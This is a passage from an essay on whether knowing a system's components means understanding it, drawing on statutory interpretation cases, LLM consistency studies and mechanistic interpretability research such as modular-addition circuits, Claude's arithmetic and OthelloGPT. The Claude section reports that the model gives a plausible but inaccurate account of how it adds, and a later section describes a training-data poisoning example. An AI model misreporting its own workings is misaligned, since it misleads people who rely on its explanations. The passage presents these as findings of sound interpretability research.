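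Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the combination reading was the natural one. For the checklist reading, a reader has to take "does not have" from the beginning of the list and insert it before each item. In three of the other conditions, Congress used "or" when it wanted a single fact to rule a defendant out. The government had admitted in a lower court that the combination reading was the most natural. Gorsuch also cited an analysis of cases from 2021, which estimated that about 66% of drug offenders would meet the requirements under the combination reading and about 44% under the checklist reading.

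Grammar still ruled out many other interpretations, such as that a defendant must have all three items to qualify. But a linguist who described the sentence completely would find two permissible structures. To decide between them, the justices had to consider how the points add up, what the rest of the statute contained and what Congress was trying to do.

### Using a gun to buy drugs

In *Smith v. United States* (1993), John Angus Smith had offered an undercover officer an automatic weapon for two ounces of cocaine. Federal law imposes an additional prison term on anyone who "uses" a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. At that time, the term was 30 years if the weapon was a machine gun. No one disputed the grammatical structure of the law, but the Court had to decide whether offering to trade a gun for drugs counted as "using" it.

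The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he did. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that people can use a gun in more than one way, and that Smith used his as payment. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that using an instrument normally means using it for its intended purpose. If someone asks whether you use a cane, they want to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's in the hall.

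Scalia's argument resembles Grice's. The literal meaning of "use" may cover displaying a cane, but people who ask about using canes usually mean something narrower. The Court later considered the reverse trade in *Watson v. United States* (2007), and held that someone who gives drugs and receives a gun does not "use" the gun. Parsing "uses a firearm" as a verb and its object could not have settled either case, because the grammar is the same whichever side is right.

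### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this problem with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of cases in which it is uncertain whether they apply.

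*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of an ambulance. The uncertainty here is different, because everyone outside a courtroom would agree that an ambulance is a vehicle. People hesitate to apply the rule because they doubt that whoever wrote it wanted to keep ambulances away from someone having a heart attack. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher who replied to Hart in 1958, imagined local patriots wanting to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He thought one cannot interpret a rule without asking what it is for, even when its words seem to apply.

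Hart thought that in the penumbra the law may not yet contain an answer, and a judge has to choose. On his view, if no court or legislator has settled whether bicycles count, someone who doesn't know the answer may not have failed to understand anything. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He thought that hard cases usually have a right answer, even if good lawyers disagree about it, and that judges should look for the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole.

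### Asking language models what legal words mean

Some American judges have started to consult language models about such questions. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He later asked about "physically restrained", because a court had to decide whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also mentions Judge Joshua Deahl, who asked a language model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, to test a claim about common knowledge.

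Newsom reasoned that language models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can help predict how ordinary people use words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether a large amount of training text is enough. They suggest that the models may mostly imitate what people write about word meanings, such as dictionary definitions, rather than infer meanings from how people use words.

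The researchers took 138 short descriptions of insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 native English speakers had judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 judgments per dispute. They gave the same disputes to 15 models and worded the question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", and then reversed the options to "no or yes". They also asked whether the model agreed that the person was not covered, so a consistent model would sometimes have to change its answer from "yes" to "no" to keep the same verdict.

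The verdict stayed the same for all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Some of the questions would confuse people too, such as whether one disagrees with the statement that somebody is not covered. But even without the four wordings that most often produced a different verdict, the verdict was the same for the other five in only a third of cases. When the researchers asked the plain "yes or no" question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

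GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments. With the plain question, its probabilities accounted for about 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. Predictions based on these probabilities matched the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". But the researchers converted the probabilities into verdicts using a cut-off based on the human answers, which a judge would not normally have. GPT-4 was also sometimes confidently wrong about what people thought. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and her insurance covered damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

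None of the 15 models is recent, and all except GPT-4 had little or no training beyond next-token prediction and learning to follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the claim that reading a great deal of text is enough. Their experiment is good evidence against that claim, but weak evidence about the models a judge would use now. They report that the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had earlier created 2,000 paraphrases for each of five legal questions and also found that the wording could make a considerable difference.

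These findings also illustrate why people say they do not understand language models. Anyone can download the weights of 14 of the 15 models. In one model with 70 billion weights, the share of "covered" verdicts changed by 46 percentage points when the researchers asked whether it agreed that the person was *not* covered, instead of whether it agreed that the person was covered. They learned this by asking the question both ways. To predict the change from the weights without running the model, they would have needed some account of how it handles the word "not".

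Even a model that predicted ordinary usage perfectly would not have settled Pulsifer's case. Gorsuch cited a survey in which ordinary Americans read a sentence with the same structure as the statute, and the largest group chose the combination reading. The Court's majority still rejected that reading. Judges consider how ordinary people understand a sentence, among other things, and can have reasons to give it less weight.

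John Nay and colleagues had earlier reached a more optimistic view of what models can do with law. In *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (2024), they tested a series of OpenAI models on multiple-choice tax questions. Accuracy improved with each new model, and GPT-4 did especially well when given the relevant legal text, though not as well as an expert tax lawyer. Nay and colleagues described this as the emergence of legal capabilities. Krakauer and colleagues include legal reasoning among the abilities that researchers have called emergent only because nobody explicitly trained the models for them. Emergence in this sense describes the training and doesn't explain how a model gets from a tax rule to the correct answer.

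### Where a network differs from a law

The comparison between networks and laws is seriously flawed because a network's weights and input determine its output, but a statute's sounds and grammar do not determine the law. The justices in *Pulsifer* relied on sentencing guidelines and on their view of what Congress wanted, and Fuller's patriots might be allowed their memorial because of the park's purpose. A critic can reasonably say that someone who knows only the grammar fails to understand the law because they lack most of the information that determines it. The comparison therefore does not show whether someone with all the information about a network could still fail to understand it.

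Unlike a network's computation, a statute's legal effect can depend on where it is applied. Before the Supreme Court ruled in March 2024, federal appeals courts disagreed about the safety valve. The court covering California had adopted the combination reading, while the court covering Iowa had adopted the checklist reading. So in 2023 a defendant with three non-violent two-point offences could qualify in California but not in Iowa, even though the wording of the statute was the same.

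Courts can also make an answer correct by ruling that it is. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, lower courts have had to use the checklist reading, even if their judges find Gorsuch more persuasive. But if researchers announce that a network recognises wolves by their ears when it actually uses the snow, their announcement is false.

The nine justices were close to knowing every statute, precedent, guideline and relevant fact about Congress, and they still split six to three. If Dworkin is right and the case had a correct answer all along, some excellent lawyers had the relevant facts and missed what followed from them. That would support the claim that a person can know everything that determines an answer and still not understand it. But if Hart is right and the materials did not determine an answer, the split is no evidence for this claim, because there was nothing to miss. An argument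 about neural networks should not depend on this dispute in legal philosophy. Chess is a better example, since everyone agrees that the rules determine the result of perfect play.

One small part of *Pulsifer* avoids the difficulty. If every three-point offence really adds three points and every two-point offence really adds two, then anyone with B and C also has A. This follows from the definitions, without reference to purposes or institutions. Yet someone could understand each of the three items and still miss this consequence, even though they have everything they need to work it out.

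### Understanding the law without phonology

Lawyers do not need phonology for their work, and most of them probably could not explain how the "th" in "this" differs from the "th" in "thin". A lawyer who has been deaf since birth can understand a statute as well as anyone else. European Union law has official versions in 24 languages, and these versions are supposed to have the same legal effect even though they sound very different. Knowing the sounds of a legal text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the law.

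Syntax is a less convincing example, because lawyers have to know the grammar of the language in some sense. Most can tell that "does not have A, B, and C" has two readings, even if they cannot state the grammatical rules that allow both.

People can also understand something about a network without knowing its weights, such as that an image classifier relies on snow. Similarly, Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that a scientific model can represent real patterns without showing what causes them. Johannes Kepler's model of the solar system describes how the planets move but not the forces that move them. It still predicts that Venus will go through a full set of phases, like the Moon, because Venus orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does. Ladyman and Nefdt think that language models can likewise be good scientific models of certain aspects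 of human language even if they do not reveal the mechanisms behind it.

This part of the comparison also has limits. If everyone started to pronounce "defendant" differently, courts would still hand down the same sentences. But changing a network's weights can change its output, so anyone who wants to explain how the network produces its answers will eventually have to deal with the weights. In this respect, weights are more like a statute's syntax than its sounds. A lawyer can usually ignore phonology, but someone who knows only that a network relies on snow is missing something that matters.

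### What the comparison can support

The comparison with law is good evidence that a complete and exact description of something at one level need not answer the questions people ask at every other level. Critics sometimes seem to assume that it must, but they need to argue for this in each case. For a network, they have the start of an argument, because the weights and input fix the output. But they must still show that people can get from the weights to the answer by reasoning they can follow.

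A lawyer can also say that nobody understands a badly drafted tax rule and mean that nobody can tell which of two companies owes the tax, not that the rule is mysterious.

The comparison cannot show that any particular network has something worth finding beyond its arithmetic. People already know that purposes and precedents matter in law, because courts use them every day. Researchers still have to find out whether a network has a useful description in terms of snow, chess moves or anything else, and they may not find one.

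## What researchers learn by taking apart systems whose parts are already known

One way to test the sufficiency claim is to study a system whose parts researchers already know completely and see whether they learn anything. Suppose they have every weight of a network but cannot predict what disabling a certain group of units would do. They study the network without changing it, work out what those units do, and then correctly predict the result before trying it. In that case, they did not understand this about the network beforehand, even though they knew all its components.

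The answers have to be checkable, because a researcher could find an appealing pattern in a network's activity and still be unable to predict anything with it.

### Looking for Donkey Kong in a microchip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the inside through a microscope, and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, tiny electrical switches. A simulator built from this map can play the original video games while recording the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

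Engineers understand this chip well. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. To add two numbers, the chip uses circuits called adders. The simplest adder takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and produces a sum digit and a carry digit. The sum digit is 1 when exactly one input is 1 (an "exclusive or"), and the carry digit is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The adder consists of a few standard circuits called logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

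Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would reveal any of this. One such method is to damage part of an animal's brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They imitated it by forcing one transistor at a time to stay switched on and trying to start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They counted a game as failed if the chip never drew the game's first picture.

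| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

No transistor in the chip is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, although someone who took these results at face value might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, which the three games happen to use differently as they start up. The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

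*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns about the same mistake in research on brains and neural networks. An experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. For example, when scientists briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song suffers at once, but if they destroy the region, the song gets worse only for a while. The sudden silence seems to disrupt other regions that normally receive its signals, so the experiment reveals little about what the region itself contributes.

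The other methods did not do much better on the chip. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they knew these had no direct connection to brightness. A statistical test of which areas influence which got some connections right, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its sums, on the chip's other small stores of numbers. Another technique reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals. One closely matched the chip's actual clock signal, but that does not explain how the chip adds.

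The study is easy to overinterpret. Engineers already understood the chip, and Jonas and Kording had all the information about its transistors that the engineers had. Jonas and Kording blame their failure partly on the methods. They recorded only the start of three games, and disabling transistors would have told them more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. They could also have searched for adders if they had assumed that chips contain them. They deliberately applied standard methods naively, so a more inventive team might have got further with the same data.

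Still, a complete map, a perfect simulator and an unlimited supply of recordings were not enough to understand the chip. Its engineers did understand it, but they had designed it and knew about the adders before there were any transistors to examine. Nobody designs the internal organisation of a trained network, so a fairer test would be a network that nobody could explain until someone worked it out from the weights.

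### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 plus 20 equals 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on about 3,800 of them. It also got nearly all the other pairs right, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

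The method they found is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where people add modulo 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and three hours add 90. The total is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, which is 1 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by two numbers, its cosine and its sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It can then find the coordinates for the sum of two angles A and B without ever calculating the angles themselves:

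cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

The cosine and sine for 10 o'clock are 0.5 and −0.87, and those for 3 o'clock are 0 and 1. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87 on a clock and would score more than 0.99 on a circle with 113 numbers. To separate them more clearly, the network adds up the scores from several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. For the clock, a second circle could put each hour 150 degrees after the previous one instead of 30. The table shows how this helps when the right answer is 1.

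| Candidate | Score with 30-degree steps | Score with 150-degree steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Candidates that score high on one circle tend to score low on another, and only the right answer gets the maximum score on both. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five circles. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the two numbers next to it would each score about −2.

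The researchers' first clue was that the activity inside the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. They then tested the account by ablation, which means removing or replacing something in the network to see what happens. For 433 of the 512 units in the hidden layer, a formula with the sines and cosines of a single circle fitted the unit's activity well. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 units with the values from these formulas, the network's accuracy did not change and its loss rose by only 3%.

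The researchers also edited the scores directly. Removing any one of the five circles made the loss much higher. Removing nearly everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%, so the rest had mostly been making the predictions worse. When they kept only the part of the hidden layer's activity unrelated to the five circles, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 numbers the same probability.

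Someone who knew about the circles could have predicted most of these results, while someone who knew only the weights would have had to run the network after each change. The weights were the same before and after the study, so Nanda and colleagues did not gain a missing part. They point out that the work took a lot of manual effort on a tiny network with a single task. Their account is also incomplete, since the five circles explain about 95% of the variation in the scores.

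### Clock or pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different procedure. In these networks, the researchers had fixed how much each position contributes when the transformer averages information across positions, so these shares no longer depended on the inputs. This made it harder for the network to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which the formulas above require.

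These networks could instead find the point halfway between the two inputs. On a clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1 o'clock, and the halfway point of each pair lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. The pair 5 and 8 also adds up to 1 o'clock, but its halfway point is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. So the halfway points for every pair that adds up to 1 lie on a single line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network only has to find which line is closest to the halfway point. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza procedure because the regions around these lines look like slices.

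The procedure has a weakness that the clock method lacks. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The network then cannot use the halfway point to distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and a network with only one circle should get those pairs wrong.

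Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one of a network's circles. As predicted, its accuracy fell to zero when the inputs were certain distances apart, and it got only 32.8% of the answers right overall. With three circles it got 91.4% right, presumably because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. A network that seemed to use the clock method got every answer right with three circles.

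Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute what looked like a clear case of two networks learning to do the same task in different ways. They downloaded a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had made public, grouped the hidden units that used the same circle, and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed a flat disc, as one would expect from the Pizza procedure. They conclude that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm, and that the clock version is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

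If they are right, part of the earlier account of the clock is wrong. The experiments in which Nanda and colleagues removed circles would still show which circles their network depends on, but the network would combine the inputs differently from how that account describes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proposes one general procedure for all such networks, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats exactly how a trained network uses its circles as an open question. Researchers who can inspect every weight have spent years correcting each other's accounts of how these networks add two numbers, so it seems odd to insist that there is nothing left to understand about them.

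### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even the "exclusive or" task has more than one solution. The network described earlier counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. The following network produces the same four outputs by checking whether either input is larger than the other:

k1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

k2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = k1 + k2

These networks give the same outputs in all four cases, but disabling the second hidden unit affects them differently. In the counting network, the output changes only when both inputs are on, from 0 to 2. In the comparing network, it changes only when x2 alone is on, from 1 to 0. The intact networks also differ when both inputs are 0.5, with the counting network outputting 1 and the comparing network outputting 0.

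A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and examined every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Different "circuits", or subsets of a network's connected units, could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could fit several interpretations of what its units computed. The explanations passed the tests researchers commonly use, even though they were incompatible with each other.

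If two explanations of a network are incompatible, they usually imply different results when something inside the network is changed, and researchers can test this by making the change. Such tests help answer the objection that these explanations are just stories people tell about the arithmetic, which is a serious worry about any explanation that rests only on reproducing the network's outputs. If two explanations imply the same result for every possible change, it matters much less which one a person uses, just as it makes no difference whether someone describes a point on a circle by its angle or by its coordinates.

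### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models are far larger than these networks, and nobody trains them specifically to add. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Before looking inside, one might guess that it had memorised large tables of sums, or that it added the units first and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

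*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the model Anthropic studied adds numbers using two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that determines its last digit. If the estimate were "somewhere in the nineties" and the last digit were 5, the answer would have to be 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing addition during training. So asking a model how it works can produce a wrong answer that sounds reasonable.

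*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how the tracing works. A model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things; one neuron, for example, was active for both academic citations and Korean text. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate Claude's neurons using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". For a given prompt, the researchers then drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and how they affected each other.

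Lindsey and colleagues say that this method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what was going on in the model. The graph describes the imitation, which does not match Claude perfectly. It also takes as given which earlier words the model draws information from, without explaining how the model chooses them. Understanding one graph took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

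The published examples are the successful ones, so they do not show how the model usually works. For most of the prompts, the researchers say they could not satisfactorily explain the answer, even though they had a complete record of the calculation and a powerful tool for analysing it.

### Do these findings only redescribe the weights?

These graphs add to understanding if they let people predict something that they previously could find out only by trying it. That holds even if, as a critic may say, everything in the graphs was already in the weights and researchers have only found a friendlier way to describe it.

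Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that the model mostly got there in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, although there was also a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If so, changing "Texas" to another state inside the model should change the answer, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

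The account also predicts what suppressing a feature should leave unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became less active, but the features that prepare the model to name a capital hardly changed. The model then named a different state's capital. When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model no longer named a capital.

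In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a rhyming couplet, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they activated the features for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". These changes worked only at the line break, where the graph suggested that the model chose its rhyme. The researchers found signs of such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

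Some of these experiments are stronger evidence than others. The way Lindsey and colleagues made their changes guaranteed that some of the effects on other features would match the graph, so they put the most weight on changes in the model's answers. They also labelled the features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results. But swapping Texas for something that was not an American state sometimes required a much stronger change, so the two-step account does not explain everything about how the model represents places.

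The graph shows which numbers to change to make the model answer "Sacramento". A list of billions of weights does not, although a critic could still calculate all these effects from the weights by running the altered model. The graph also showed that researchers were wrong to expect the model to choose the rhyme only at the end, so they had not already understood how it writes a couplet.

### A board inside OthelloGPT

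Researchers can agree that a network contains some information and still disagree about how to describe what the network does with it. OthelloGPT, the small transformer that learned Othello only from lists of moves, is the best-known example. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A player who already has a disc at one end of a row of the opponent's discs can capture the row by placing a disc at the other end.

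Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network in 2022 and used small programs called probes to read the contents of each square from its internal activity. When they altered this activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predicted moves mostly changed to fit the altered board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that much simpler probes also worked if they looked for "my disc" and "my opponent's disc" instead of "black" and "white". This makes sense because the legal moves stay the same if the colours of the player and all the discs are swapped. Someone who used only a simple probe for black and white might have wrongly concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board.

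In 2024, another group of researchers argued that OthelloGPT had learned "a bag of heuristics". They found units that seemed to apply very local rules, such as one that covers a single stretch of one row and matters only if a player has just moved at its end. On this view, the network has a large collection of rules that together usually give the right result, rather than the general procedure a human player uses to capture discs in any direction.

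These accounts may be compatible, because a network could use many local rules to keep track of a board. But they lead to different predictions about the effect of disabling a single unit. Disabling a unit that belongs to a general procedure should cause mistakes all over the board, while disabling one that applies a local rule should mostly cause mistakes on a few squares. The collection of rules might also fail in a rare position that none of them covers. The experiment with the altered discs is at least some evidence that the network uses its board to choose moves.

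Knowing that OthelloGPT represents the board is useful even if this is only part of the explanation. Someone who knows it can change one disc in the network's representation of the board and predict roughly which moves the network will then output as legal, though they can't yet predict what it will do in every unusual position.

### Research in 2026

Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. They have become better at finding features and circuits, and more cautious about what those findings mean. Hu and colleagues describe several questions researchers should ask when a finding looks meaningful. The table applies these questions to a feature that is active when a text is about Texas.

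| Question | How a researcher could try to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is a single feature the right thing to look at? | See whether a group of features predicts the behaviour better |
| Does the model use the information? | Remove the feature and see whether the answer changes |
| What does the feature do? | Predict which later values should change if it is removed, and which should not |
| How does it work together with other parts? | Change several parts, separately and together |
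| Is this true more generally? | Try other prompts, and models trained from different random starting points |

Researchers can know what information a network stores without knowing how much of it the network uses. The network that adds modulo 113, for example, stored its input numbers on six circles but made significant use of only five. A researcher who had looked only at how the numbers were stored might have included all six circles in an explanation of how the network adds.

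Removing a part can also mislead researchers, as it did with the microchip. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers disable certain components of a language model, later components sometimes partly make up for the loss, to an extent that depends on the input. A component may therefore seem unimportant even though the model normally relies on it. Changing several parts at once can help with this problem, as experiments on mice show. When scientists briefly silenced one half of a brain region that prepares movements, its activity recovered soon afterwards, but when they silenced both halves at once, it did not. Each half can apparently restore the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

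The features are not always reliable either. Researchers usually find them by training an additional network, which can divide up the same activity in more than one way. Retraining it from a different random start may change many of the individual features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that larger groups of features are more stable, so a claim about one feature may fail to replicate even when a claim about its group holds up. They also think measurement choices affect every result in the field, much as the choice of probe did with OthelloGPT.

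Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap could widen as models grow. They report that the field is still working out its standards, with some researchers demanding that claims about what happens inside a model be falsifiable and reproducible. They propose a common way to evaluate such claims. One risk they list for this research is false confidence based on a partial or incorrect explanation.

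Barez and colleagues also describe researchers with different goals. Some hope for a complete account of how a model works. Others would be satisfied with partial explanations that help with a practical task, such as detecting or changing one kind of behaviour. A partial explanation can be correct about the question it answers. The engineers who built the 6502 could explain how the chip added two numbers without knowing which transistors would stop *Donkey Kong* from starting.

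## Whether knowing how a model was trained is enough

The engineers of the 6502 decided how their chip would add. People who build a neural network do not decide how it will tell a dog from a wolf, but they do choose the architecture, data, objective and learning rule, which together produce the weights. A critic who no longer claims that knowing the weights is enough can therefore argue that people understand a network because they understand how it was trained.

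The claim that knowing how a model was trained is enough to understand it is in one way more plausible than the claim that knowing its parts is enough. Nobody can take in billions of weights, but a person can read how a model was trained in an afternoon, except for the training data, which is too long to read.

### A short program and a large result

Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) makes the best case that knowing how a network was trained is enough to understand it. A network that recognises objects in photographs takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define, but after training it has millions of weights. Students learn in ordinary courses what those lines do, and engineers who understand them can change them to build networks for other problems. Someone who had only the architecture and the trained weights could use the network for its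 original task, but would have little idea how to adapt it.

Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, and that people's understanding of the network is "massively more shallow" than their understanding of the code. They suspect that a network trained on a complicated world may have no short description. They think people currently understand the training recipe best, and that neuroscientists might also learn more from studying how brains learn than from studying what each connection does.

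This is a good reason to study how a model is trained, but it does not help the critic, whose argument works only if understanding the training means understanding the trained model.

### What the recipe settles and what it leaves open

The recipe does answer some what-if questions. For example, gradient descent usually works through the training data in small batches, and an engineer may ask what would happen if the batches were twice as large. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), training often follows nearly the same path if the engineer also doubles the step size and takes half as many steps. People can explain and use this rule without looking at the model's weights.

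Questions about the finished network are harder to answer. Of the two "exclusive or" networks described earlier, one counts the inputs and the other compares them, but both have zero loss on the four cases. The data and the objective therefore don't favour either one, and gradient descent would leave either unchanged. But the networks produce different outputs when both inputs are 0.5, and someone who knew the training recipe but not the starting weights could not predict which output to expect.

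The training data can at least suggest what a model might rely on. Someone who looked through the wolf network's training photographs might notice that most of the wolves stood in snow, and guess that the network would rely on the snow. But the photographs also showed the wolves' ears, which the network could have used instead. To find out which it used, the person would have to test the network or look inside it.

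The training procedure, the starting weights and the order of the training examples together determine the resulting network. But using them to predict what the network will do means training it and observing what it does. This doesn't require understanding the network, just as turning the dials of a sealed machine doesn't require understanding how the machine works.

### Why training is hard to anticipate

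*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses "learning opacity" to mean that people do not understand how the weights change during training. This is close to what Boge calls opacity about how a network learns. Unlike weather forecasters, who cannot measure the air exactly, the people who train a network have its exact starting weights and the exact rule for changing them, so the opacity does not come from a lack of information. They still often cannot tell, even roughly, what training will do before they run it. Stein and Raidl trace this to three properties of training.

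One is sensitivity to the starting weights. A formula from population biology illustrates this kind of sensitivity. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives almost 1.

Engineers usually draw a network's starting weights at random, and must choose how widely to spread them. Stein and Raidl think this choice matters more than the exact values. They cite an experiment in which a network failed to learn at all with one spread but learned to classify images with another. They also say choosing well is often guesswork.

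Sometimes theory can replace guesswork, though. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs of about size 1, each multiplied by a random weight that is as likely to be negative as positive. The products partly cancel, so the total is typically only 100 (the square root of 10,000) times the size of a weight. If the weights are about 1, the total is about 100, and after three such layers the numbers reach about a million, ignoring any nonlinear function the units apply. If the weights are about 0.01, the numbers stay close to 1. Simon and colleagues note that this square-root rule follows easily from a standard theorem of probability. Someone who understands it can predict that a spread of weights suited to 100 inputs per unit will be ten times too wide for 10,000.

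Feedback is another source of opacity, because each weight's next change depends on the current values of all the others. In the example of the fitted line, y = a + bx, when a and b were both 0, the loss changed at a rate of −6 as a increased. If b alone rises to 1, the rate for a becomes −3, because the line is already closer to the observations. Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be one reason why nobody has a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, which can go wrong, for example if they choose experiments that favour the result they want.

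But feedback alone does not make training hard to understand. Training the fitted line also involves feedback, and anyone who knows some algebra can work out that the line will end up at y = 2x. The difficulty with large networks must come from feedback combined with other things, such as the number of weights and the bends in the units.

Networks are also sensitive to their training data. In one experiment, researchers taught a network to recognise shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switching to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its performance on new shapes depended on when they switched. In another, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

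Stein and Raidl take this as an example of an effect that nobody could anticipate by looking at the data. That is true, but Koh and Liang made the altered image by calculating which small change would do the most damage. So people can sometimes use mathematics to anticipate effects of training data that they cannot see by looking at it.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be unavoidable, since a network without these three properties would learn in a fundamentally different way. They also suggest looking for a coarse-grained description of training, which might be possible even if nobody can ever follow the individual weights.

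### Changing one weight by a ten-billionth

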